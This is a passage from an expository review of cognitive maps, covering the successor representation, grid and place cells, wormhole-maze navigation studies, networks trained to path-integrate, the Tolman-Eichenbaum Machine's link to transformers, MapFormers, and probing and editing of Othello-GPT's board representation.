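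Let $T$ be the matrix of probabilities that the animal moves from each place to each other place in one step. The probabilities for two steps are $T^2$, for three steps $T^3$, and so on. If each step of delay multiplies the weight of a visit by $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, the expected visits are

$$M = I + \gamma T + \gamma^2 T^2 + \dots = (I - \gamma T)^{-1}$$

where $I$, the identity matrix, counts the visit the animal is making now. The second equality is the usual formula for a geometric series, applied to matrices.

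Take a track with three places, where the rat always runs from A to B to C and an experimenter then lifts it out. With $\gamma = 0.5$,

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first row gives the firing rates of the cells for A, B and C while the rat is at A. The second column is the place field of the cell for B, which fires at 0.5 at A, 1 at B and 0 at C. The cell starts firing before the rat arrives and stops once it has left, so its field is skewed backwards along the track. If the rat instead wandered in both directions and turned round at the ends, the same column would be 0.67, 1.33 and 0.67, a symmetrical field. Experimenters have found the backward skew in rats that repeatedly run one way along a track.

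The rat multiplies $M$ by the rewards to get the value of each place. If food worth 8 is at C, the values of A, B and C are 2, 4 and 8. If the food moves to B, the values become 4, 8 and 0, but $M$ doesn't change. A rat could also learn $M$ before it had found any food, which would explain latent learning.

The rat can learn $M$ one step at a time, without seeing the whole track. After each step, it can add the visit it has just made to its previous place to the discounted visits it expects from its new place, then move its old estimate for the previous place a fraction of the way toward that total. Suppose each place initially predicts only itself and the fraction is 0.1. After the first run from A to B, the entry for B in A's row rises from 0 to 0.05, and with repeated runs it approaches 0.5. This procedure builds a map-like structure entirely from sequences of places.

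The model also accounts for the effects of barriers. An animal can't get quickly between two nearby points on opposite sides of a wall, so fields in the model usually stay on one side. In a maze where a new barrier forced rats to take a detour, the fields near the barrier changed much more than fields further away, as the model predicts. A simpler theory, in which firing depends on the walking distance to the centre of the field, can also explain these effects, but it can't produce the backward skew.

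In a ring-shaped pool with a hidden platform, more place fields clustered around the platform than anywhere else, which fits the model. But the model also predicts that the fields there should be larger than elsewhere, and they were not. Stachenfeld and colleagues therefore call the model an incomplete account of how reward affects place cells.

The successor representation is also poorly suited to Tolman's shortcuts, because $M$ depends on the routes the rat usually takes. If someone opened a door from A straight to C, the matrix would still predict a run through B until the rat had used the door. The representation lets the rat adapt immediately when food moves, but not when the routes change.

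### Why the eigenvectors look periodic

Stachenfeld and colleagues also argued that grid cells hold a compressed version of $M$ that uses its eigenvectors. An eigenvector here is a pattern of values over places that $M$ scales without changing the pattern's shape, and the scaling factor is the eigenvalue.

Consider a circular track with four places, where a rat steps left or right at random. Applying $T$ to a pattern replaces each value with the average of its two neighbours. A wave keeps its shape under this averaging, because

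$$\frac{\cos k(s-1) + \cos k(s+1)}{2} = \cos k \cos ks$$

Here $s$ is the position and $k$ sets how quickly the wave repeats. Since $M$ is a sum of powers of $T$, it has the same eigenvectors, and an eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $T$ becomes $1/(1 - \gamma\lambda)$ in $M$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the four patterns are:

| Values around the ring | Eigenvalue of $T$ | Eigenvalue of $M$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
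| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | −1 | 0.67 |

Long, smooth waves have the largest eigenvalues. A brain that kept only these waves would lose little of $M$ and filter out much of the noise, which tends to vary sharply from place to place. Keeping waves of several lengths would give it a coarse and a fine description of the environment.

On an open floor, three waves of equal wavelength at 60 degrees to one another add up to a triangular lattice like that of a grid cell. However, all waves of the same wavelength have the same eigenvalue, so two waves at right angles, which produce a square lattice, are an equally good solution. The argument therefore explains why grid cells are periodic, but not why their lattice is triangular.

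### Sounds, birds and emotions

This mathematics doesn't require the states to be places. Aronov, Nevers and Tank (2017), in *Mapping of a non-spatial dimension by the hippocampal/entorhinal circuit*, tested whether the cells depend on physical space by training rats to control the pitch of a tone. A rat pushed a joystick to raise the pitch from 2 kHz and got water if it let go between 15 and 22 kHz. The pitch rose at a different speed on each trial, so the rat couldn't succeed by waiting for a fixed time.

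The task affected the firing of 40 per cent of the recorded cells in the hippocampus and 51 per cent of those in the entorhinal cortex. Some fired around one particular frequency whatever the speed, much as a place cell fires at a location. The affected cells included 25 per cent of the place cells and 34 per cent of the grid cells that Aronov and colleagues had identified while the rats foraged. Almost none of the hippocampal cells responded when the experimenters played the same tones to rats that weren't doing the task, so the cells weren't simply responding to sound.

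The figure of 40 per cent includes cells that fired when the rat pressed or released the joystick. *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* reports that only 5.5 per cent of cells in the hippocampus and 9.4 per cent in the entorhinal cortex followed a particular frequency. *Brain Bases for Navigating Acoustic Features* adds that people associate high notes with high positions, so pitch may not be entirely separate from space. The experiment still shows that the same cells can take part in both tasks, but it is weaker evidence that they map sound as thoroughly as they map a room.

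Most of the evidence in people comes from brain scans. Functional MRI measures changes in blood oxygen across large numbers of neurons, so it can't pick out individual grid cells. But neighbouring grid cells share an orientation, so their combined signal should depend on whether someone is moving along the lines of the lattice, and this effect should repeat with every 60-degree change in direction.

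Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens (2016), in *Organizing Conceptual Knowledge in Humans with a Grid-like Code*, looked for this sixfold signal in a "space" of cartoon birds whose two dimensions were neck length and leg length. Participants first learned which birds went with which Christmas symbols. In the test, as described in *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space*, they watched a bird change shape for one second, imagined the change continuing for four more, and chose the symbol they would have reached. The ratio of leg change to neck change gave the direction of travel. The researchers found the sixfold signal in much the same brain regions as during spatial navigation, and it was consistent in sessions more than a week apart.

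Ma and Kragel (2026), in *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, found a similar signal when people followed changes in emotion along two dimensions, from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to excited. It appeared for both faces and phrases, so it probably didn't depend on how the pictures looked. But finding such a signal doesn't show that people need a grid to do the task. In *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps*, people quickly transferred what they had learned to a rotated version of a task, but the grid-like signal in the parietal cortex adjusted only later.

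### A metric map or a graph of places

Grid cells suggest that the brain measures space in a single coordinate system. A successor representation needs only the transitions between places, so it is closer to a topological map, or graph, of connected places. A labelled graph is between the two. It gives each path an approximate length and each junction approximate angles, but these measurements need not be consistent with each other. Someone who remembers walking 3 m east and then 3 m north can work out that the starting point is about 4.2 m to the south-west, without coordinates for every place they know.

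Chrastil and Warren (2014), in *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, let people explore an unfamiliar environment and then asked them to find targets in it. People most often took routes they had never travelled, so they hadn't merely memorised routes. They also tended to choose the shortest path over longer ones with the same number of connections, which means they knew something about distance. These results fit either a labelled graph or a metric map.

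To separate the two, Warren, Rothman and colleagues (2017), in *Wormholes in virtual space*, had people wear a headset and walk through a virtual hedge maze containing eight objects. No flat map can represent one version of the maze correctly, because two invisible "wormholes" moved people 6 or 10 m to another part of the maze and turned the maze by 90 degrees while they kept walking normally in the real room. The view was the same on both sides of a wormhole, so people could not see the jump. Everyone also learned to walk from a home position to each object by a route without wormholes, which gave them enough information to build an ordinary map.

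One group learned the wormhole maze as easily as a second group learned a normal one, and on 84 per cent of the relevant trials they took the shorter route through a wormhole. In the main test, the hedges disappeared and people had to walk straight from one object to another. They were off by an average of 4 degrees in the normal maze and 37 degrees in the wormhole maze. The errors in the wormhole maze were towards where the object would have been if they had gone through the wormhole, which was 45 degrees from its actual direction.

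The same people could walk correctly from home to the cactus, but from the bookcase they headed somewhere else. In a single coordinate system, the cactus can have only one location, and the direction from the bookcase to the cactus must be opposite to the direction back. In the wormhole maze, the two directions were on average 75 degrees away from being opposite. No one in this experiment reported noticing anything strange. Warren and colleagues suggest that people reset their path integration when they recognised an object, and so never compared its two locations.

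A second experiment tested whether people's cognitive maps were stretched or torn. Eleven people each walked from the same starting object to three neighbouring targets, one of them near a wormhole. In 66 per cent of cases, the directions they chose put two of the targets in the wrong order. Stretching a continuous map cannot change that order.

Warren and colleagues argued that a distorted but consistent map would place each object between its two apparent locations, whereas people's shortcuts went 83 to 94 per cent of the way to the wormhole location. *Metric information in cognitive maps* reanalysed their data with a different kind of distorted map, made by finding the flat coordinates that best fitted the path lengths and angles in a labelled graph. This map predicted people's shortcuts as well as the graph did, even though it couldn't represent the maze correctly. Warren and colleagues'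 results therefore rule out an accurate metric map much more firmly than they rule out a distorted one.

Other wormhole experiments favour the graph. Glennerster (2020) found in *Pointing errors in non-metric virtual environments* that where people pointed was best explained by a model in which regions of the maze were distorted and also rotated independently of one another. Muryy and Glennerster (2021) found in *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments* that people could usually find the shortest route in impossible mazes despite these large pointing errors, though they relied more on turns that had previously led them to a target.

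The most recent experiment supports the opposite view. McAvan and McNamara (2026), in *Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments*, had 64 people explore two virtual rooms joined by a hallway. For half of them, the rooms overlapped by about a metre, so their combined interior was larger than the space that contained them. When these people later arranged the objects from the rooms on a floor plan, they drew two nearly square rooms side by side, almost exactly like those who had seen an ordinary layout. None of them put the objects near the middle in the overlapping order they had experienced. McAvan and McNamara conclude that people had formed an incorrect but consistent map.

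Drawing a floor plan may have encouraged this answer, because people had to put both rooms in one flat drawing. In a separate task, people imagined standing at one object and pointed to another. Some of the correct directions in the overlapping layout were opposite to those in the ordinary layout, so anyone pointing according to the ordinary layout should have been wrong by nearly 180 degrees. The average error was 82 degrees, which fits neither layout well.

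The two environments also differed in what people could see. Warren and colleagues limited their claim to places that people view one at a time, but people could see four objects together in each of McAvan and McNamara's rooms. Remembering the wormholes was also useful because they offered shorter routes, whereas people gained nothing by remembering the true proportions of the overlapping rooms. People may store local distances and reconcile them only in some surroundings. Testing this would require varying the visibility of the objects and the usefulness of the impossible routes separately in the same environment.

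## Do trained networks develop codes like place cells and grid cells?

Artificial networks let neuroscientists choose the training task, which they can't do with the tasks that shaped a rat's brain. If a lattice of firing fields is the natural way to do path integration, a network trained to keep track of its position should develop units (the artificial counterparts of neurons) with such lattices. The activity of each unit is one of the network's activations. Several networks have developed these lattices, but researchers disagree about whether they came from the task or from design choices.

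### Networks trained to track position

Most of these experiments use recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. At each step, the network computes new activations $g_{t+1}$ from its old ones and the latest movement $a_t$:

$$g_{t+1} = \sigma(W g_t + I a_t + b)$$

Here $W$ and $I$ are weights, $b$ is a list of constants, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Only $g$ carries information forward, so it has to contain any information the network has about its position.

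In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a network of 100 units this way. It received a simulated animal's speed and direction at each of 500 steps, and two weighted sums of its activations had to match the animal's x and y coordinates. Training also penalized high activity, as a rough equivalent of the energy that neurons use. Cueva and Wei then plotted each unit's average activity at every location. Some units were active at several points on a regular lattice, although nothing in the input was periodic. Others were active along a wall, in parallel bands or in irregular patches. Neuroscientists have recorded cells of all these kinds in the entorhinal cortex. The wall units appeared early in training and the grid-like ones later, and young rats develop the corresponding cells in roughly the same order.

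However, the shape of the lattice depended on the arena. It was rectangular in a square arena and closer to triangular in a triangular or hexagonal one, whereas a rat's grid cells usually fire in a triangular lattice even in a square box. Cueva and Wei suggested that laboratory rats have experienced enclosures of several shapes, and that rats raised in a single square one might develop square lattices.

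In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino and colleagues (2018) also gave their network velocities, but trained it to predict the activity of simulated place cells and head-direction cells. About a quarter of the units in one layer (129 of 512) counted as grid-like. The team then gave this code to an agent that learned by reinforcement to find goals in virtual mazes. The agent outperformed both an expert human player and agents without the code. In a simplified version of Tolman's sunburst maze, it took more direct routes through newly opened doors, which the other agents didn't reliably do.

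These results are good evidence that the learned code supports shortcuts, but it's less clear that the code consists of grid cells. Researchers usually classify units by a grid score, which is high if a unit's activity map matches itself when rotated by 60 degrees. Smoothed maps of random values also have blobs of similar size and spacing, and some score well by chance. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reports other researchers' concern that Banino's units are no more grid-like than smoothed noise.

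### How the training target can set the lattice

The strongest claim that path integration leads to hexagonal grids comes from Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. They found these grids in trained recurrent networks whose activations could not be negative. Simulated place cells usually have a Gaussian shape, a smooth bump of activity centred on one location. Sorscher and colleagues subtracted a second, wider bump, so that each cell was active at its centre and suppressed in a ring around it.

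This subtraction matters because any pattern of activity over a floor is a sum of waves. In a single bump, the longest waves are the strongest. If we take a bump of width $s$ and subtract one that is twice as wide but has the same total activity, the strength of a wave that advances by $k$ radians per unit of distance is

$$S(k) = e^{-s^2k^2/2} - e^{-2s^2k^2}$$

This is zero for the longest waves ($k = 0$), close to zero for very short ones, and greatest at $k \approx 0.96/s$. If $s$ is 10 cm, the strongest waves are about 65 cm long. A network can reproduce most of this target with waves of about that length, so the choice of $s$ determines the approximate spacing of the grid.

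Requiring activity to be non-negative helps explain why the lattice is triangular, which the successor representation left unexplained. Three waves at 60 degrees to one another, each varying between −1 and 1, add up to a pattern with peaks of 3 and troughs of −1.5. Two such waves at right angles form a square pattern with peaks of 2 and troughs of −2. A network therefore has to add less constant activity to the triangular pattern than to the square one to keep it from going below zero.

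### The challenge and the reply

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks to path-integrate in a simulated arena 2.2 m wide. They varied the type of network, the nonlinear function, the training procedure and the target, focusing on settings that had produced grids before. Most networks learned to estimate their position to within 10 cm. Schaeffer and colleagues counted a network as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a grid score above 0.8, and very few networks met this criterion.

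The training target had the biggest effect on whether grids developed. Networks trained to output coordinates or the activity of Gaussian place cells didn't develop them. Networks trained on place cells with a suppressed surround did so only if the surround had particular properties. Earlier papers had described these place cells as the difference between two bumps of equal height, but their code gave the bumps equal totals instead. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the equal-height version, no grids appeared. In the formula above, equal heights would multiply the second term by 4, which would make the longest waves the strongest again.

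Even among the successful networks, almost all had only one module, unlike a rat's brain. The width of the target determined the module's spacing, so the spacing was not a prediction that neuroscientists could test. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that these models would probably never have predicted grid cells if nobody had already known about them. Fiete said in the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022) that networks usually don't produce grid cells under less specific requirements, "even though they still solve the path integration task".

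In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues disputed the charge of fragility. They argued that their published theory already specifies which targets should produce lattices, so new simulations of networks trained on other targets were not evidence against it. But Schaeffer and colleagues had also tested targets inside the range where the theory predicts grids. In their densest search of that range, only one of 1,086 runs had better grid scores than networks trained on the function from the earlier code, and two more runs with those settings but different random starting points did not. In a 2023 follow-up, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues maintained that path integrators almost never learn grid-like tuning unless researchers insert it separately.

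The grids are reproducible. *Learning grid cells by predictive coding* (2024) found similar grids in both a standard recurrent network and one whose connections changed only according to local activity, as synapses are thought to do. This makes the model more biologically plausible, but it doesn't settle whether the brain has a target of the required shape. Dorrell and Whittington note that Gaussians fit recorded place cells better than bumps with a suppressed surround. They don't think sensitivity to the settings rules out the model, since the brain could use the settings that work.

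### What path integration contributes

Other networks show that path integration and grid-like units can occur separately. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) found grid-like units in a network that navigated by vision and had no memory, so it could not have been adding up its movements. The grids were hexagonal only when training used a low learning rate and a strict limit on the size of each weight update, and otherwise tended to be four-sided. Conversely, the model in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* path-integrates without grid cells.

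Dorrell and Whittington argue that path integration nevertheless explains why the cells in a module share one orientation, which an efficient code for position cannot explain. Models that only encode position can produce hexagonal patterns, but their lattices fall into two groups about 30 degrees apart, which experimenters don't see in rats. Adding path integration aligns the lattices. In an aligned module, a step north shifts activity from a given cell to the same neighbour wherever the animal is, so one update rule works everywhere. Alignment makes the code less efficient at telling places apart, because every cell in the module fails to distinguish the same pairs of locations.

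Dorrell and Whittington conclude that networks robustly learn grids if they must path-integrate, encode position, and satisfy biological constraints such as low, non-negative activity. This is a narrower claim than that path integration alone produces grid cells, and they concede that the exact set of constraints is unclear. For example, *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) reports that hexagonal patterns in its networks depended on also requiring equal steps in any direction to change the activations by equal amounts. Producing several grid modules requires further conditions. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several aligned modules emerge as the best solution, and both stop rewarding the network for separating the codes for two positions once those codes are far enough apart.

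### Which units track the position?

A network with aligned, hexagonal grids may still not use them to path-integrate. Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells*, tested this by pruning, or removing chosen units from a trained network. The units whose joint activity lay on a torus in every environment had firing patterns that looked like bands rather than grids. These units were crucial for path integration, but the grid-like ones were not.

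According to Chu and colleagues, as described by Dorrell and Whittington, the network splits movement across the floor into two directions and tracks each with a ring of units. Each unit responds to progress in only one direction, so its map shows parallel bands. The network then combines the bands into grids because its training target favours patterns of that wavelength. In this account, the grids are part of how the network produces its output and have little to do with how it tracks position.

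In rodents, by contrast, evidence suggests that grid cells do contribute to path integration. Removing a type of receptor from the region around the entorhinal cortex disrupted grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and the animals became worse at path integration. Estimated connections between grid cells and conjunctive cells also match the circuit that neuroscientists had proposed for shifting the activity as the animal moves. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that the brain and standard trained networks seem to path-integrate by fundamentally different mechanisms, even where their units have similar maps.

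### The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine

A rat that has learned one room has to learn where things are in the next, but it doesn't have to relearn how space works. Whittington, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine*, built a network based on this distinction. They named it after Tolman and Howard Eichenbaum, who studied the hippocampus's role in memory for relations.

The network receives a sequence of observations and the action that led to each one, and has to predict the next observation. For example, someone walks north from the bakery to the bank, east to the café, south to the school, and then west. Anyone who knows that these four moves cancel out can predict the bakery, even if they have never walked there from the school. The network makes the prediction as follows:

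1. A structural code $g$ represents the current location. Each action $a$ has its own weights $W_a$, and the network path-integrates by computing $g_{t+1} = \sigma(g_t W_a)$.
2. A sensory code $x$ represents what is there, such as the bakery. It contains no information about location.
3. The network binds the two codes by multiplying every number in $g$ by every number in $x$. If $g$ has two numbers and $x$ has three, the combined code $p$ has six. A unit in $p$ is active only when a particular part of the location code coincides with a particular sight.
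4. It stores $p$ by strengthening the connections between units that are active together.
5. To predict the next observation, it computes the next $g$, uses it to retrieve the stored $p$ that matches best, and reads $x$ out of that.

Retrieval also works from $x$ to $g$, so the network can use a familiar sight to correct its path integration.

The weights $W_a$ change slowly, over training in many environments with the same structure but different contents. They have to produce a different code for each location, and the same code each time the network returns to a location, whatever path it takes. The memory connections change at every step and store the contents of only one environment.

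After training, when the network returned to a location by a link it had never used, it correctly predicted what it would find there. Its accuracy in a new environment depended on how many locations it had visited, not on how many links it had used. It also worked with family trees. Given that Bob is the brother of Cat, who is Fran's mother, it answered that Bob's niece is Fran. Researchers had labelled the actions and trained the network on other family trees, but this inference was new. The network therefore has a cognitive map in the sense used here.

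Some units in the structural code resembled grid cells and others band cells, and these units kept their relations to one another in new environments. Units in the combined code resembled place cells, and their fields moved to apparently random locations when the environment changed. Part of this resemblance comes from the design, because Whittington and colleagues divided the network into parallel streams in advance. Dorrell and Whittington acknowledge that this division built in the modules.

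The model also made a prediction about real animals. A place-like unit combines a sight with a structural code, so when its firing field moves between environments, it should land where the same grid-like units are active, though perhaps on a different peak of their lattice. Biologists had generally thought that place fields move at random. Whittington and colleagues tested the prediction on recordings of place and grid cells from two earlier experiments with rats and mice. They measured how active each grid cell was at the centre of each place field, and correlated this activity between environments. The correlation was 0.32 for 115 pairs of cells in one experiment and 0.27 for 64 pairs in the other, both higher than chance, compared with 0.31 in the model. These correlations are modest, but they are better evidence for the model than its units' resemblance to real cells, because the model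 implied a relation between cells that nobody had built into the recordings.

### The link to transformers

In *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021) showed that this kind of memory is closely related to a transformer's attention step. In this step, the transformer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from each position's activations. It then compares the current position's query with every key and adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match better.

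Suppose the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine has two memories, the bakery at location code (1, 0) and the bank at (0, 1), and its current code is (0.9, 0.1). Multiplying the codes number by number and adding the results gives a similarity of 0.9 to the bakery's location and 0.1 to the bank's, so the network retrieves mostly the bakery. In general, it retrieves

$$\hat{x}_t = \alpha \sum_{\tau < t} (g_t \cdot g_\tau)\, x_\tau$$

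where $\alpha$ is a constant. This is attention with the location codes as queries and keys and the observations as values. A transformer also passes the similarities through a softmax, a function that turns them into positive weights adding up to 1. The match is exact only for a single step of retrieval without the nonlinear function, and if certain extra weights are constant, as Whittington and colleagues expect them to be after training.

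To turn a transformer into a version of the machine, they restricted its queries and keys to the position codes and its values to the observations, and let it attend only to the past. An ordinary transformer needs position codes because attention alone ignores order, and these codes usually record only an item's position in the sequence. They changed this so that the network computes each code from the previous one and the latest action, using the same equation as for $g$. The code therefore returns to its earlier value when the route returns to the bakery, however many steps have passed.

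The modified transformer learned from fewer examples than the original machine, and its position codes developed grid-like and band-like patterns. Whittington and colleagues say that the relation to the brain rests on the mathematics, not on this resemblance. However, the mathematics links transformers to a model of the hippocampus, not to the hippocampus itself. It also doesn't imply that ordinary language models contain grid cells, because those models lack position codes that are updated by actions.

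### MapFormers

The modified transformer has to apply its action weights one step at a time, which makes it slow to train on long sequences, and researchers have to specify which inputs are actions. *MapFormers* (Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) removes both limitations for maps on which the order of moves doesn't matter. Its networks receive actions and observations in one unlabelled sequence and learn to turn each item into a set of rotation angles. For example, one of these angles might be 30 degrees for "right", −30 degrees for "left", and 0 for "tree" and "lake". After "right, tree, right, lake, left", the total is 30 degrees, the same as when the tree appeared. Because the angles add up, the network can compute the totals for the whole sequence in parallel.

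RoPE, a common position code in language models, also uses rotations, but it rotates by the same angle for every item. Rambaud and colleagues compared MapFormers with RoPE transformers on a two-dimensional grid, scoring only predictions at places the network had already visited. The best MapFormers, with one layer, scored 100 per cent, and 99 or 100 per cent on sequences that were twice as long and had fewer objects. A RoPE transformer with four layers scored 82 per cent, and 68 per cent on the longer sequences.

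In the MapFormer, opposite actions corresponded to opposite movements and observations to almost no movement, so the network had learned on its own which items were actions. This pattern is more direct evidence of path integration than a grid-like map would be, because it shows how each input changes the represented position. A version that could represent movement in only one dimension scored 66 per cent on the two-dimensional task.

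The advantage on ordinary language was small. A 12-layer MapFormer reached a perplexity of 18.79, compared with 19.14 for RoPE. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The MapFormer showed no clear improvement on a test of grammar. Many relations depend on order. For example, a father's brother is not the same as a brother's father. MapFormers can learn maps of such relations, but then have to process the steps one after another.

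### Place-like units in vision and language models

Luo, Mok and Love, in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, looked for spatial cells in networks that had not been trained to navigate. They gave object-recognition networks views from different positions in a virtual room and found many units that resembled place cells, border cells and head-direction cells. Such units appeared even in networks with random weights. This can happen because neighbouring positions have similar views, so a unit that responds to one view will often respond to views from nearby positions.

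Luo, Mok and Love could also decode the viewer's position from the activations, even after excluding the units that looked most spatial. The information was therefore spread across the network, and the place-like units had no special role in carrying it. Schøyen's pruning experiment differs because it tested whether a network could still do its task. An object-recognition network has no navigation task, so their result shows that the activations contain information about position but not whether the network uses it.

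Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared language-model features with place cells in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines. In fixed-width text, the model has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit, but its input tokens don't show how many characters they contain. The researchers found features (recurring patterns in the activations) that were each active over a limited range of character counts. Together these ranges covered the line, much as place fields cover a corridor, and the ranges further along the line were wider.

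The model computes the count by adding up the lengths of the tokens so far, which is comparable to path integration in one dimension. It then compares the count with the line width to estimate the space left. When Gurnee and colleagues edited these representations, the model's predictions about line breaks changed, so the model uses them. That conclusion doesn't depend on the features' resemblance to place cells. Overlapping ranges are a convenient way to represent any continuous quantity, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the model has a map of anything beyond the line.

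A place-like or grid-like unit is good evidence that a network carries information about position, but only weak evidence about how the network uses it. To show that the unit has the same function as a brain cell, researchers would have to remove or alter it and find that behaviour changes much as it does when the brain cell is disrupted. Standard path-integrating networks have so far failed this test for grid cells. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine has passed a different test by predicting how the locations where place cells fire change between environments.

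## What does a network trained only on board-game moves represent?

Board games make it easier to check what a network represents, because researchers can use the list of moves to work out the latent state (the exact position) and the legal moves at every step. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) tested transformers trained on chess moves, using only prompts. The transformers' predicted moves suggested that they kept track of the board, but could not show in what form. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent world representations*, looked inside a network trained on a simpler game, Othello. Three of them later wrote the definition of a world model given above.

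### The rules of Othello

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. At the start, two discs of each colour fill the four central squares, and Black moves first. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc, meaning that an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of opposing discs runs from the new disc to another disc of the player's own colour. Every trapped disc changes colour. Discs never leave the board, so a filled square stays filled.

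Suppose Black starts on D4 and E5, and White on D5 and E4. If Black plays C5, the white disc on D5 is trapped between C5 and E5 and turns black. White can then play C4, C6 or E6, each of which traps one black disc. If White plays C4, the disc on D4 turns white. The list of moves is now "C5, C4". It doesn't include D4 or D5, although both have changed colour, or the colours of the discs placed on C5 and C4. A network that receives only this list would have to infer these colours to determine which moves are legal next.

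### Training on moves alone

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and 512 numbers per position in its residual stream. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that players can fill during a game. The network started with random weights, and nothing in its input indicated that there was a board or two players, or that C4 is next to B4.

One version of the network learned from 20 million games of random legal moves. These games contain no strategy, so the main thing to learn from them is which moves are legal. Another version learned from about 110,000 championship games between people. On games that neither version had trained on, the move given the highest probability was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time for the random-game version, 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

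The network might have done this by memorising games. To test this, Li and colleagues removed a quarter of all possible games from the random training data by excluding those that opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. A network trained on 20 million games with the other three openings had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent on test games. Some test positions may have appeared in training, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board. But the network receives only moves, so it could benefit from this only by recognising that two different lists of moves had led to the same position.

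### Reading the board

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about half the time. The table gives the lowest error each kind of probe reached at any layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
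| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Training the network made little difference to the linear probes but a large difference to the nonlinear ones. The untrained network is a useful comparison because its activations also preserve some information about the moves. Mitchell objected that the nonlinear probe could easily compute the board from the moves by itself. If so, it should have done better than 25.4 per cent on the untrained network. This only partly answers her objection, since training may also have arranged the moves in a form that is easier for a probe to use.

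In the random-game network, the nonlinear probe's error fell from 11.3 per cent after the first layer to 1.7 per cent after the seventh, so the network seems to build up the board over several layers. The error rose again to 4.6 per cent after the last layer, which has to produce the next move. The probes were most accurate for squares that had been in their current state for some time, but not too long. Li and colleagues took this to mean that the network takes time to register a change and later partly forgets it.

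### Editing one square

To find out whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues edited it. They chose a square and the state they wanted it to have, then adjusted the activations $x$ until the probe gave that answer. The method is the one normally used to train a probe, except that it changes the activations and leaves the probe's weights alone:

$$x \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}$$

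Here $L$ measures how far the probe's output is from the board the researchers wanted, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. They made the edit at the latest move in the sequence, starting at a middle layer. Later layers could still use unedited activations from earlier moves and partly restored the original board, so the researchers repeated the edit after every layer up to the last.

In the example above, White could play C4, C6 or E6 after Black's C5. If an edit turns the disc on D5 back to white, there are five legal moves: B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. The test therefore takes the network's five most probable moves and counts an error for each illegal move among them and each legal move missing from them. If the network's five were B5, C4, C6, D3 and E6, it would have two errors, because it included C6 and left out F5.

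No legal game can produce this edited board, because Black always has four discs and White one after the first move. Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits that produced boards reachable in legal play and 1,000 that produced unreachable ones. After the edits, the network's predictions averaged 0.12 errors for reachable boards and 0.06 for unreachable ones. Without the edits, its predictions would have averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors when scored against the same boards.

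The unreachable boards are the more demanding test. As Li and colleagues argued in the first version of their paper, the probe might have been computing the board from an internal record of the moves, without the network itself representing the board. If so, the network should have had difficulty making correct predictions for an unreachable board, because no list of legal moves leads to one. Its success suggests that it can represent an arrangement of discs separately from the moves that produced it.

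They also used edits to measure how much each square contributed to a predicted move, by changing the square and seeing how far the move's probability fell. In the random-game network, almost all the contribution came from the squares that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares also mattered, which makes sense because good players choose moves strategically, based on much of the board.

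### Why "mine or theirs" is linear and "black or white" is not

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was nonlinear "in an essential way". Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was a result of how the squares were labelled. They trained linear probes on the same random-game network to predict whether each square held a disc belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine"), a disc belonging to the opponent ("theirs") or no disc. These probes were 99.6 per cent accurate at the best layer, while linear probes for black, white and empty reached only 75 per cent.

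A disc's colour depends on whether it belongs to the player about to move and on which player that is. Let $m$ be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour $c$, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then $mt$.

| Owner | To move | $m$ | $t$ | $c = mt$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move | Black | 1 | 1 | 1 (black) |
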